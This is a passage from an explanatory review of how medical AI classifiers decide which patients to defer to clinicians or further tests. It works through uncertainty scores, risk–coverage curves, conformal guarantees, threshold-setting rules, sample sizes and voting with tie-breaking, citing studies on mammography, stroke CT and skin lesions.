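With no evidence for either diagnosis (a = b = 0), the uncertainty u is 1 and the predicted probability p is 0.5. With a = 8 and b = 0, u is 0.2 and p is 0.9. With a = b = 40, u falls to 0.02 while p is still 0.5. The score u therefore distinguishes a lesion unlike any in the training data from one with strong evidence for both diagnoses. But a rule that defers only when u is high would accept the prediction for the second lesion, even though that prediction is no better than chance.

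The formula also limits how much information u adds to the top probability. Since neither amount of evidence can be negative, the top probability cannot exceed 1 − u/2. Mahin and Li report an average u of about 0.12 for correct predictions and 0.65 for errors. A lesion with u = 0.65 has a top probability of at most 67.5%, so deferring every patient at or below that level would have caught it too. However, u can still sort patients with middling top probabilities by the reason for the doubt.

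### What a risk–coverage curve can hide

Researchers use risk–coverage curves to compare confidence scores. The curve plots the error rate among the predictions a system keeps against the share it keeps, from the single most confident prediction up to all of them. Albzour and Lam measured this error rate for Pap smears. If the score is useful, the curve starts low and climbs to the classifier's overall error rate, whereas a random score gives a roughly flat curve. The area under the curve (AURC) summarises it in one number, and lower is better.

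The curve ranks patients by confidence, so their scores must be on a common scale. Albzour and Lam split their data into five parts and recalibrated a model for each with its own temperature. When they pooled the predictions, the same confidence could correspond to different chances of error in different parts, and they warn that the pooled AURC can differ appreciably from the average of the five separate AURCs. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) avoids this by ranking images only within each part. It also reports generalized risk, which is the number of errors among accepted cases divided by the number of all cases. If a system accepts 10 of 1,000 cases and gets one of them wrong, its ordinary risk is 10% and its generalized risk is 0.1%.

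Neither version distinguishes a missed disease from a false alarm. That distinction can matter, as in the skin-lesion study, where Mahin and Li simulated sending the most uncertain lesions to a dermatologist. Accuracy on the remaining lesions rose from 92.4% with no referral to 95.1% with 10% referred and 98.2% with 20% referred. They conclude that the strategy would make missed cancers less likely, but they don't report how many the system still missed at each referral rate.

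The other reported figures limit how many missed lesions could remain after referral. Of 10,010 lesions, 1,954 needed a biopsy. Before any referral, the system missed 149 of these and raised 612 false alarms, for a total of 761 errors. Referring 20% left about 8,008 lesions. At 98.2% accuracy, about 144 of those were misclassified, so referral removed about 617 errors. In the worst case, it removed all 612 false alarms and only 5 missed lesions, leaving 144 still missed. In the best case, it removed all 149 missed lesions. With 10% referred, the reported accuracy is consistent with no reduction in missed lesions.

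The worst case is unlikely, since Mahin and Li found that missed lesions in particular had high uncertainty on average. But a few dozen missed lesions could still have low uncertainty, and those patients would go home without a biopsy.

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses a more suitable measure in a study of 39,970 retinal photographs. Among patients with sight-threatening disease whom the system does not send for further tests, it calculates the share that the system classifies as safe. It also splits the model's epistemic uncertainty by label, so that uncertainty about severe disease can count for more than uncertainty between two mild grades. The number of missed cases still needs to be reported alongside this rate. For example, if a system keeps 100 severe cases and misses 10 of them, its rate is 10%. If it then sends 50 of the correctly identified cases for further tests, the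 rate doubles to 20%, although it misses the same 10 patients.

### Confidently wrong cases

All of these scores pick out doubtful cases, so they miss wrong answers given with high confidence. Halil, Sitnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, tested commercial stroke software on 1,419 emergency head CT scans at a Bulgarian hospital. Of these, 201 showed ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. The software flagged 119 of the strokes and missed 82, with only two false alarms.

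If the missed strokes had scored just below the software's threshold, a narrow deferral band would have caught them. They mostly hadn't. Their median score was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, a quarter of them scored zero or close to it, and only about a quarter scored above 0.35. (The manufacturer doesn't disclose the threshold itself.) The study's sensitivity figures show how far down a band would have to reach:

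| Send to a reader everyone who scores at least | Strokes recovered, of the 82 missed | Strokes still missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 27 | 55 |
| 0.20 | 37 | 45 |
| 0.10 | 54 | 28 |
| 0.055 | 54 | 28 |

The study can't show how many healthy patients such a band would include, because Halil and colleagues assigned a score of zero to every healthy patient the software hadn't flagged. Specificity therefore stays at 99.8% wherever the threshold is set. They treat the low thresholds as exploratory, partly for this reason.

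They also describe the low scores as a sign that the software was uncertain. If the score is a probability of stroke, a low score is closer to a sign of confidence: 0.18 means 82% confidence that there is no stroke, and a score near zero means almost complete confidence. The software more likely missed these strokes because they were hard to see on the scans. Up to a third of ischaemic strokes show no clear dark area on CT in the first hours, so a low score can fit the image even when the patient has had a stroke. No confidence score computed from that image can be relied on to find those patients. An MRI scan or a CT scan of blood flow might find them, and the reason to order one is the patient's symptoms.

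The networks in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021), in *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, trained 50 networks for each of several diagnoses. On chest X-rays, all 50 gave the same label for every patient, although they were often wrong about pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The networks that used hospital records to predict whether a patient had any of a list of chronic conditions were unanimous for 86% of patients. A rule that deferred patients whenever these networks disagreed could therefore defer at most 14%, and it barely improved the results.

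A confident error can also mislead the doctor who is supposed to catch it. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a small advance presented at a radiology conference that December. Researchers told radiologists whether the AI's result on each mammogram was reliable, and advised them to use their own judgement when it wasn't. The radiologists' sensitivity was about 95%, against 73% with an ordinary AI score and 62% with no AI. Specificity didn't differ significantly. The researchers want larger studies, and the method still depends on recognising which confident results are unreliable.

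### Training a model to defer

Instead of choosing a score and a threshold, developers can train a separate model to decide whom to defer. Liu and colleagues did this in 2021. Their second network takes the 50 probabilities from the first stage and two measures of entropy, and outputs "disease", "no disease" or "defer". A weight in the training procedure controls how readily it defers. They compared it with an earlier method that learns to defer without information from an ensemble. For fluid around the lungs, both reached an F1 score of 0.96 on the patients they kept, but the new method deferred 36% of patients and the old one 69%. (F1 normally combines sensitivity and positive predictive value.)

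The second network evidently found a pattern in the 50 probabilities that was not visible from their agreement on a label. Liu and colleagues suggest that it detected individual outliers. Their data differ greatly from a screening population, though, because they discarded patients until the ill and the healthy were roughly equal in number. They also had no readings from doctors and assumed that every deferral was equally burdensome.

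Their results also show that a summary score can hide missed diagnoses. For pneumothorax, both methods reached an F1 of 0.84, but the old one missed 58% of the ill patients it kept (a sensitivity of 42%), while the new one missed 15% (a sensitivity of 85%). F1 for the diseased group can't exceed 0.59 when sensitivity is 42%, so the reported figure must also include performance on healthy patients.

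CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, also accounts for the doctor's performance. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) first described it, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023. For each past patient, CoDoC needs the classifier's score, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis, according to DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*. It doesn't need images or access to the classifier's workings, so a hospital could add it to a commercial product.

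CoDoC estimates how often the classifier and the clinician are right at each score, separately for ill and healthy patients. It then defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician does better, given a chosen balance between sensitivity and specificity. It smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores because a small dataset with few ill patients may fit many pairs of thresholds equally well.

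In a simulation on past mammograms from 25,856 women in England, CoDoC could defer to the usual process, in which two readers assess each case and a third settles disagreements. At one setting, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9% with sensitivity at least as good, while the number of readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. DeepMind calls the settings hypothetical.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on tuberculosis screening, using chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka and five commercial systems that decide who needs a sputum test. CoDoC decided when to ask a radiologist instead of relying on the system. It raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the systems with no meaningful loss of sensitivity, but a radiologist had to read the X-rays of one in every three or four people. It did not improve results for the other two systems.

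To find out whether a better rule could have helped those two systems, the researchers let CoDoC defer patients in up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitted it directly to the patients they would test it on. Even with these unfair advantages, it could barely improve on the software alone. All five systems were better than the radiologists overall, so that alone doesn't explain the result. Deferring to a radiologist helps only in a range of scores where the radiologist does better than the software, and the two strongest systems had hardly any such range. The result applies to rules that use only the score and defer to those radiologists. Sending the same people straight to a sputum test would be a different policy, with a different cost.

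### When more deferral makes things worse

A risk–coverage curve usually improves as the system defers more patients, because it leaves out what happens to those patients. Konuk and colleagues plot a joint curve, which counts both the AI's errors on the patients it keeps and the doctors' errors on the rest.

Suppose the AI and the doctors each make 100 errors on 1,000 patients. On the 200 patients with the least certain scores, the AI makes 60 errors and the doctors make 40. On the other 800, the AI makes 40 and the doctors make 60. Deferring only the 200 to the doctors gives 80 errors, 40 from each, which is fewer than either makes alone. Deferring all 1,000 gives 100.

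Konuk and colleagues found this pattern in real data from 3,652 patients with ovarian tumours at 20 centres, with about 14 doctors' assessments for each patient. Systems that deferred some cases to doctors did better than doctors or AI alone, but beyond a certain point, deferring more cases made the results worse. The best amount of deferral varied widely between methods. One did best when the AI decided 60% of cases, and another when it decided 95%. On unfamiliar hospitals and scanners, the best systems generally relied more on doctors, and the researchers warn that a threshold chosen on data from familiar ones may not carry over. The familiar test group had only 278 patients, so the exact best point for each method is uncertain.

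*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) sets out when raising a confidence threshold improves accuracy among the accepted cases. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 removes the cases with scores between the two. Accuracy above 0.6 is a weighted average of accuracy in that group and accuracy above 0.7, so raising the threshold improves accuracy only if the removed group was the less accurate. Accuracy therefore never falls as the threshold rises, provided that no band of scores is more accurate than all the cases above it taken together. Doku calls a band that breaks this rule an inversion zone. Hospitals can easily check for inversion zones by dividing past patients into bands by score and comparing each band's accuracy with that of all the cases above it.

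Passing the check doesn't make a system useful. Doku applied it to 10,000 hospital stays that a program had to assign to one of 12 care pathways. Accuracy rose with each of the five confidence bands, from 23% to 94%. But at a threshold of 0.8, where accuracy was 93%, the program could decide only 3% of cases. The check also measures overall accuracy, which can rise while the number of ill patients missed stays the same. A hospital that wants to clear patients should run the check on the negative results alone and confirm that the share who are ill falls with each step down in score.

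Doku also found a case where the check fails. When a program predicted film ratings, withholding the predictions based on the fewest past ratings reduced the error at first. Once more than about 10% of predictions were withheld, the error rose, and it ended higher than with no withholding. After viewers' tastes had changed, the amount of past data was a poor guide to which predictions would be wrong. Disagreement within an ensemble worked much better there, though not perfectly.

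Most of these methods fix in advance what happens after a case is deferred. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, train a model to choose both who should decide and what extra information that person or program should get. It estimates the loss from errors for each combination, adds the fees for the expert and the information, and picks the lowest total. A blood test might be worth buying for a general doctor but not for a specialist who would reach the same answer without it. The experiments used fact-checking and another non-clinical task, so they did not test whether the method can choose well between a scan and a second reader.

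## How is the threshold chosen from patient data?

A hospital can calculate its thresholds if it can put numbers on the harm of a missed case and the burden of a test, and if its scores are true probabilities. Developers often have neither these numbers nor such scores. Instead, they take past patients with known diagnoses, pick a target such as 95% sensitivity, and adjust the threshold until the system meets the target on those patients. The choice of target matters a great deal because it fixes only one measure of performance, and the data determine the others.

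### Five rules on the same mammograms

Bernstein and colleagues published their counts for Mirai scores in steps of 0.01, so readers can compare rules on the same 114,229 mammograms. They chose two of the thresholds below (0.05 and 0.20), and the other three follow from their counts.

| Rule | Threshold | Mammograms cleared | Cancers among them, of 864 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of at least 95% | 0.04 | 29% | 31 |
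| No net increase in missed cancers | 0.05 | 36% | 49 |
| Radiologists can read only half | 0.09 | 53% | 109 |
| False omission rate of at most 0.2% | 0.10 | 56% | 123 |
| Highest Youden's index | 0.20 | 75% | 223 |

For a target sensitivity of 95%, the developer sorts the ill patients by score and sets the highest threshold that keeps 95% of them above it. This method doesn't use healthy patients' scores, so the target doesn't limit how many patients are sent for further tests. In this example, radiologists would still read 71% of the mammograms.

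A target predictive value limits the share of cleared patients who are ill. A threshold set for a false omission rate of 0.2% clears four times as many women with cancer as one set for a sensitivity of 95%, even though it may sound stricter. The false omission rate is still low because the cleared group includes so many healthy women.

If the number of tests is fixed, the hospital tests patients in order from the highest score down until it runs out of tests. It can do this without knowing any diagnoses, so the threshold doesn't indicate how many cases the rule misses, and someone has to measure that separately.

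Youden's index gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, which makes one missed cancer count as much as about 131 unnecessary readings. One more cancer above the threshold raises sensitivity by 1/864, while one more healthy mammogram above it lowers specificity by 1/113,365. The ratio depends only on prevalence. If 10% of the women had cancer, it would be 9, even though a missed cancer would be no less harmful. The index is also nearly flat around its peak. It rounds to 0.49 at every threshold from 0.19 to 0.22, while the number of cancers cleared rises from 215 to 247.

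### Breaking even on missed cancers

The threshold of 0.05 comes from comparing the number of cancers that clearing mammograms would miss with the number of extra cancers that radiologists might find. Of the 49 cancers that scored 0.05 or less, the radiologists had already missed 19, so clearing those mammograms would miss another 30. The radiologists had also missed 129 cancers among the mammograms that scored higher. If they now found 30% of those, they would find about 39 more cancers, which exceeds the 30 missed by clearing. At a threshold of 0.06, clearing would miss another 40 cancers, and the radiologists would find only 36 more.

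Bernstein and colleagues call the 30% hypothetical and say that the true figure is unknown, but the result depends heavily on it. If radiologists found 10% of the cancers they would otherwise miss, the highest threshold with no net loss would be 0.03, and the caseload would fall by 21%. If they found 70%, the threshold would be 0.09 and the caseload would fall by 53%. If they found none, even clearing the lowest-scoring 10% of mammograms would lose 2 cancers. At a threshold of 0.05, they would have to find about 23% to break even. At thresholds of 0.12 or higher, no improvement would be enough, because clearing mammograms loses more cancers than the radiologists had missed among the rest. At Youden's threshold, clearing loses 141 cancers, and the radiologists had missed only 66 among the rest.

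Radiologists might improve because they have fewer images to read, because a larger share of those images show cancer, or because they know that the AI selected the images. But at a threshold of 0.05, they would still read 64% of the mammograms, and the share with cancer would rise only from 0.76% to 1.1%. It isn't obvious that such a small change would help them find nearly a third of the cancers they had missed, some of which may not have been visible. If the benefit comes from knowing the AI's result, the hospital could get it without clearing anyone, by showing radiologists the result while they still read every mammogram. It would then also avoid losing the 30 cancers.

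A break-even result also hides a change in which women get a timely diagnosis. About 30 would lose one so that about 39 others could gain one. Bernstein and colleagues suggest measuring the improvement directly, by having radiologists read images without AI and then with AI at several thresholds.

### The smallest deferral band that meets an accuracy target

Patrone, Bedekar and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Decision Theory for Diagnostic Testing*, set a target accuracy for the samples that a test classifies, then look for the rule that defers the fewest samples. They worked on a saliva test for COVID-19 antibodies and called the deferred samples "indeterminate".

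Patrone and colleagues first model how results are distributed among positive and negative samples. From these distributions and the prevalence, they calculate each result's local accuracy, which is the probability that its more likely label is right. The rule defers results whose local accuracy is below a cutoff. They call this the bathtub principle because the least accurate results are deferred first, as water fills a tub from the bottom up to the waterline. To find the cutoff, a program starts at 75% and calculates the average accuracy of the results above it. The program raises the cutoff if that average is below the target and lowers it if the average is above, halving the step each time.

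The old rule for the saliva test used straight cutoffs on two measurements. On 279 samples not used to build the models, it deferred 72 (25.8%) and misclassified 1 of the other 207. The new rule deferred 39 (14.0%) and misclassified 2 of the other 240. On the 430 training samples, the new rule's accuracy was 98.8%, below the target of 99.6%. Patrone and colleagues attribute the shortfall to idealised models and chance.

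The waterline is a minimum confidence, like Chow's, but its level is set by an accuracy target rather than a cost. It has the same weakness with rare diseases. If 1% of people are ill, calling everyone negative is 99% accurate, so the smallest deferral band that meets a 99% target is empty and every case is missed. Patrone and colleagues recognise that sensitivity can become unacceptably low at low prevalence, and they suggest using separate waterlines for positive and negative results, a change that is essential in screening.

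The method also requires the prevalence. Patrone and Kearsley had earlier addressed the case where only a range is known. They call a sample positive only if that is the better label at the lowest plausible prevalence, call it negative only if that is the better label at the highest, and defer the rest. If the prevalence is between 1% and 5%, a positive label requires a result more than 99 times as common among the ill as among the healthy, and a negative label requires one less than 19 times as common.

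### Coverage first

A developer can instead fix the coverage and accept the resulting error rate. In *CanID*, Putnam, Gout and colleagues (2025) did this with a program that identifies childhood cancers from gene activity in a tumour sample. They trained it repeatedly on random draws from the training data, each time scoring the samples left out of the draw. They then set the thresholds so that about 95% of the solid tumours and 90% of the blood cancers would pass.

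Of 181 new solid tumours, 6 fell below the threshold, and the program was right about 173 of the other 175. Of 581 blood cancers from an outside source, 66 fell below the threshold, but about 8% of the remaining answers were wrong. The blood cancers were harder to tell apart, and a threshold set so that the program answers a fixed share of cases does not correct for that.

Fixed coverage also holds only for patients like those in the training data. When Putnam and colleagues tested the program on 202 tumours of rare types it had not been trained on, 105 fell below the threshold, as they should have, since the program should not label such tumours. It labelled the other 97 as types from its training data. Some of these types were closely related to the correct one, and others were not.

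*CRS-Triage* (2026), a more recent example of the same approach, builds a target coverage into the model's training so that the model does not defer too many cases.

### Conformal triage

Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, describe a way for a hospital to take an existing classifier and set thresholds with a statistical guarantee. The procedure has five steps:

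1. The hospital collects a calibration sample of its own recent patients, with known diagnoses, whom nobody used to train the classifier.
2. It chooses a target for each predictive value, and a small probability (say 5%) of missing the target that it is willing to accept.
3. For each possible lower threshold, it counts the calibration patients below it and how many of them are ill. From these counts it calculates an upper confidence limit on the false omission rate.
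4. It chooses the highest lower threshold at which that limit meets the target, provided that every threshold below it does too.
5. It sets the upper threshold in the same way, using false alarms, and defers the patients in between.

The third step makes the method cautious. Suppose the target is a negative predictive value of 95%, so that at most 5% of cleared patients may be ill. If 200 calibration patients score below a threshold and 4 of them are ill, the observed rate is 2% and the upper 95% confidence limit is about 4.5%, so the threshold passes. With 5 ill patients, the limit is about 5.2% and the threshold fails. If the hospital wants both predictive values to hold at the same time, it has to divide the 5% chance of error between them.

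The guarantee requires new patients to resemble the calibration sample. Formally, the calibration patients and the new patient must be exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they arrived carries no information. The guarantee still holds if the classifier is poor, but the hospital will have to defer more patients.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a program that detects bleeding and other serious abnormalities on head CT scans. They calibrated it on 3,000 of 9,122 scans, with targets of 90% for the positive predictive value and 95% for the negative predictive value. They report results for three ways of combining the scores of a scan's slices. On the remaining scans, the positive predictive value was 91% to 92%, the negative predictive value was 94% to 96%, and the rule deferred 3% to 19% of scans. (Their text gives a deferral rate of 14%, which matches none of the three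 results.) They report that a single threshold with the same negative predictive value would have given 233 false positives instead of 8.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also tested the thresholds on 827 scans that a senior neuroradiologist had carefully labelled. The negative predictive value was only 87%, 89% and 94%, so at worst 13% of the "low-risk" patients had an abnormality, against a target of 5%. They attribute this to the calibration labels, which came from routine radiology reports and probably missed some abnormalities. The method guarantees only agreement with those reports, so if some ill patients are reported as healthy, patients are at greater risk than the guarantee implies.

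### What the guarantee does not promise

A guaranteed negative predictive value is an average over everyone the rule clears, so an individual's risk can be much higher than the average. Among the mammograms that Youden's threshold would clear, 0.26% came from women with cancer, but the rate was about 0.03% among those scoring 0.02 or less and 0.56% among those scoring between 0.19 and 0.20.

The average error rate can also meet its target while the rate in one subgroup is far above it. Suppose a rule clears 900 patients from one group, 3% of them ill, and 100 from another group, 20% of them ill. Overall, 4.7% of the cleared patients are ill, which meets a 5% target. A hospital that wants a guarantee for the second group needs a separate calibration sample from that group.

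Rava and Gang (2026) point out in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* that a good predictive value also does not limit the share of ill patients who are called negative. Their method chooses both thresholds to limit this share and the share of healthy patients called positive directly. Both shares count only patients who get a decision. Among the threshold pairs that meet these limits, the method keeps deferrals as low as it can. They have tested it on data about reoffending and credit default, and it is worth testing on medical data.

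Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, show how large the gap can be. They used a more common conformal method, which gives each patient a set of plausible labels that is guaranteed to contain the true one for, say, 90% of patients. They applied it to 123 people with lung cancer, 28 of whom died within two years, and "released" a patient without human review only if survival was the only label in the set. After an adjustment for the group's lower death rate, the sets contained the true outcome for 91% of patients and only 43% needed review, but the rule released 39% of the patients who died.

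The 90% promise allows this because most patients survived. If a share π of patients are ill and the sets may be wrong for a share α of everyone, the sets are certain to include "ill" for only

1 − α/π

of the ill patients, or for none if this is negative. With α = 10% and π = 22.8%, that is 56%. In a screening programme where 1% are ill, a 90% promise is compatible with missing every case.

Calibrating separately on patients who died cut the share of those patients released without review to under 2%, but reviewers then had to see 96% of all patients. This happened because the calibration samples contained only about 7 deaths on average, and the method needs at least 9 before it can release anyone at the 90% level. The exact percentages are uncertain with so few deaths, but this explanation doesn't depend on them.

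A guarantee doesn't limit the number of deferrals either. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) reports that its prediction sets contained the true outcome nearly 90% of the time, as intended, but 73% of the sets contained both preterm and term birth, so they didn't indicate which to expect.

### How many ill patients it takes

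Suppose a hospital wants to show that its rule clears fewer than 1% of ill patients. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses among n ill patients would be 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 299, so the hospital needs at least 299 ill patients with no misses to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. It needs 473 ill patients if the rule misses one of them, and 628 if it misses two.

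A rule with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, will usually fail this test, because it has only a 22% chance of missing none of 299 ill patients. The hospital should therefore plan for considerably more than 300 ill patients.

Finding that many ill patients is hard when the disease is rare. At the cancer rate in Bernstein and colleagues' data, finding 299 cancers takes about 39,500 mammograms, and someone has to follow up the women with low scores as carefully as the rest. A separate claim about a subgroup, such as women with dense breasts, would need another 300 cancers from that group. Developers can recruit ill patients from clinics instead, but those patients may have more advanced disease that is easier to detect.

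Patrone, Binder and colleagues (2023) say in *Analysis of Diagnostics (Part I)* that developers of laboratory tests typically have about 100 training samples or fewer. Even if all 100 samples came from ill patients and the test missed none, this would show only that the miss rate is below about 3%.

These numbers are for the share of ill patients missed. It is much easier to find 300 cleared patients who all turn out to be healthy, but that shows only that the false omission rate is below 1%, which means little when the disease is rare. Showing that it is below 0.05%, the rate in the low band of the invented example, takes about 6,000 cleared patients who are all free of the disease.

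One response is to keep updating the threshold after the rule is in use. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025) describes a method for deciding whether to give each new patient a test that reveals the truth or rely on a prediction, using a cautious threshold updated from past results. The paper proves that the error rate stays below a set limit with high probability. It also proves that the number of extra tests, compared with a rule based on full information from the start, grows only with the square root of the number of patients, so a hundred times as many patients would mean roughly ten times as many extra tests. The proof assumes that risk follows a particular formula (a logistic model). The limit covers all errors together, so for a rare disease it would have to be far below the prevalence.

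### Tuning and testing on the same patients

Suppose a developer has scores for 50 ill patients and sets the threshold just below the lowest score. The rule misses none of the 50, but only because the developer chose the threshold to fit them. A 51st ill patient is equally likely to hold any rank among the 51, so has a 1 in 51 chance of scoring lowest and possibly being cleared. The expected miss rate for new patients is therefore up to about 2%, even though the observed rate is 0%.

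With n ill patients, the corresponding average miss rate is 1/(n + 1), so keeping it to 1% takes 99 ill patients. Being 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%, rather than meeting the target on average, takes 299. Both calculations assume that the developer chose the score and the rule before looking at these patients' data. If the developer tries ten scores and keeps the one that did best, the choice partly reflects luck, which neither calculation accounts for.

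*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measures how choosing and testing a cutoff on the same data affects the apparent accuracy of a nine-question depression form. The researchers drew samples from a large pooled dataset, picked the best cutoff in each sample, and compared its accuracy there with that of a cutoff of 8 in the full data. Sensitivity was overstated by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people, 4.9 in samples of 200, 2.2 in samples of 500 and 1.8 in samples of 1,000. Specificity was within one point at every sample size. Overstating sensitivity is the more dangerous error for a rule that clears patients, because it understates how many ill people the rule misses.

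Researchers usually set the threshold on one group of patients and test it on another. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* chooses thresholds on a subset of images kept separate from the test images. It also redraws this subset at random many times to measure how much the threshold varies.

When few patients are ill, splitting the data can leave too few of them in each group to set or test a threshold. Li and colleagues divided their 123 patients into three groups, one to adjust the scores, one to set the thresholds and one to test the result. With 31 patients in the second group, there was a 77% chance that it would contain too few deaths for the separately calibrated rule to release anyone. Enlarging that group to 61 patients cut the chance to 1%, but left only 31 patients, about 7 of whom died, to test whether the rule was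 safe.

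## What should be done with tied votes and "suspicious" results?

A hospital may have several opinions on one patient, from different models, repeated runs of one model, or different readers, and needs a rule for combining them. Under most voting rules, a patient counts as positive when at least k of the n votes are positive. If k is 1, any positive vote is enough, and if k equals n, every vote must be positive. A simple majority requires more than half.

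Suppose that four models each have a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and that their errors are independent, so one model's mistake on a patient doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong. They vote on 10,000 patients, 100 of them ill:

| Positive votes needed | Ill patients missed | Healthy patients called positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.01 | 3,405 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.4 | 518 |
| 3 of 4 | 5.2 | 37 |
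| 4 of 4 | 34.4 | 1 |

Raising k works like raising a threshold on a single score, and the best k can differ between findings. In *Application of Supervised Machine Learning*, a program looks for antibody patterns in at least three images of each blood sample. Most patterns need support from two images, but one image is enough when the pattern depends on a type of cell that may appear only once.

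Voting discards how sure each model was. If three models give a patient 0.45 and a fourth gives 0.95, the majority at a 50% threshold is negative, but the average score is 0.575, which is positive. *Histopathologic image–based deep learning classifier for predicting platinum-based treatment responses* tested three ways to combine two models that predict whether ovarian cancer will respond poorly to chemotherapy: requiring both models to predict a poor response, requiring either one to, or requiring their average score to exceed a threshold. With two models, the "both" and "either" rules differ only when the models disagree, so choosing between them means choosing how to treat a tie.

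### Four ways to handle a tie

In the example with four models, 94.8% of ill patients get a positive majority, 4.9% get a tie and 0.4% get a negative majority. Healthy patients also get a tie 4.9% of the time, so a tie leaves the patient's probability of disease at the prevalence. At 1% prevalence, 486 of the 10,000 patients have tied votes and about 5 of those are ill. Testing every tied patient takes about 100 tests for each case found.

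Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the prevalence exceeds the lower threshold. With the costs used earlier (100 for a missed case, 10 for a false alarm and 1 for a test) and the imperfect test, the lower threshold is about 1.7%. The hospital should clear tied patients at 1% prevalence and test them at 5%. The total costs for the 486 tied patients agree:

| What happens to tied patients | Cost at 1% prevalence | Cost at 5% prevalence |
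|---|---|---|
| Call them negative and clear them | 486 | 2,430 |
| Call them positive and treat them | 4,811 | 4,617 |
| Test them all | 775 | 960 |
| Add a fifth model and test those it flags | 169 | 553 |

The last row assumes that the fifth model costs nothing to run, is as accurate as the others and makes errors independently of them. At 1% prevalence, its vote moves a tied patient's risk to either 8.3% or 0.1%. The hospital can then clear most of these patients and test only about 52.

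Letting the fifth vote break the tie is a mistake here. A patient with three positive votes and two negative ones still has only an 8.3% chance of disease, and treating all such patients without a test brings the total to 530, which is higher than the total from clearing every tie. Researchers often use an odd number of models to avoid ties. *Machine learning approach yields epigenetic biomarkers of food allergy* did this with up to 101 classifiers, and notes that an even number would also work if ties counted as allergic. An odd number guarantees a majority, but a patient with a narrow majority may still fall in the deferral band.

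A tie is neutral only when the models are as good at recognising illness as at recognising health. For four independent models with sensitivity s and specificity c, a two–two tie multiplies the odds of disease by

[s(1 − s) / c(1 − c)]²

If sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 95%, a tie raises a 1% risk to about 10%, because a positive vote is stronger evidence than a negative one. If sensitivity is 95% and specificity is 85%, a tie lowers the same 1% risk to about 0.14%. A hospital should therefore check how many of its own patients with tied votes turned out to be ill before it sets a rule for ties.

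### Where published systems send ties

Few published systems have explicit tie rules, and most of those rules send the patient to a doctor rather than to a confirmatory test. In *A ensemble methodology for automatic classification of chest X-rays using deep learning*, Vogado, Araújo and colleagues (2022) label each image in an examination as confidently normal, confidently abnormal or borderline. One confidently abnormal image makes the whole examination abnormal. Otherwise, the examination is normal only if normal images outnumber borderline ones, so a tie goes to a doctor.

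On 18,787 test examinations, this rule left 45% to the physician. It classified 6,010 as normal, of which 101 were abnormal, a false omission rate of 1.7% (which the paper calls the false discovery rate). About a third of the images in the full dataset were abnormal, so the cleared group was much healthier than average. But Vogado and colleagues don't report how many of the errors came from examinations with split votes, so the value of the tie rule is unknown.

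The ensemble in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* sends an image to a radiologist if its networks' predictions differ too much, regardless of their average. It applies an ordinary deferral band to the remaining images.

Checking for disagreement between scores may add little if the average score is already in use. Nazarov, Gharib and colleagues (2026), in *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?*, studied 811 patients with two ultrasound images each. When they kept the most reliable 80% of predictions, ranking by the average score left 43 errors, and adding the difference between the two scores left 42. The two measures overlap, since scores that average 0.9 can differ by at most 0.2. Disagreement between one model's scores for two images may also be a weaker signal than disagreement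 between separately trained models.

Another option is to have an arbitrator weigh the reasons for each vote. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) gives this role to a language model acting as the senior physician. In its example, two specialist models reject a diagnosis of mastitis (inflamed breast tissue) because there is no fever or abscess, and a third accepts it because of redness and swelling. The arbitrator accepts the diagnosis because fever and abscesses are late signs. This is sensible here, but an arbitrator can also overrule a correct majority or minority, so it needs testing on many cases like any other voter.

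### When the voters share their mistakes

Real models rarely make independent errors, because they learn from similar data and analyze the same image. Suppose that none of the four models can detect the disease in 8% of ill patients, and that the models make independent errors on the rest. Each model can still have a sensitivity of 90%, but 8% of ill patients now get a unanimous negative vote and only about 0.25% get a tie. Testing every tie would miss the 8%, because the models don't disagree about them.

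Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, found a large group of such cases. They trained five types of network on a public collection of skin images, and all of them misclassified the same 823 images. If the networks had erred independently, they would have shared about three errors at most. Six experienced dermatologists then diagnosed 190 of these images and 80 that every network had got right. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the true diagnosis was 0.08 for the images the networks got wrong and 0.61 for the others. Some of the images were blurred.

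More readers would not have settled most of these cases. To avoid ties among six dermatologists, Cino and colleagues had the most experienced one assess the images an extra time, which made the number of votes odd without adding another person's opinion. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that two models failed together more often than chance would predict on lesions that two dermatologists both got wrong, but not on lesions that both got right. For lesions that are hard to judge from a photograph, a biopsy is more useful than another opinion on the image.

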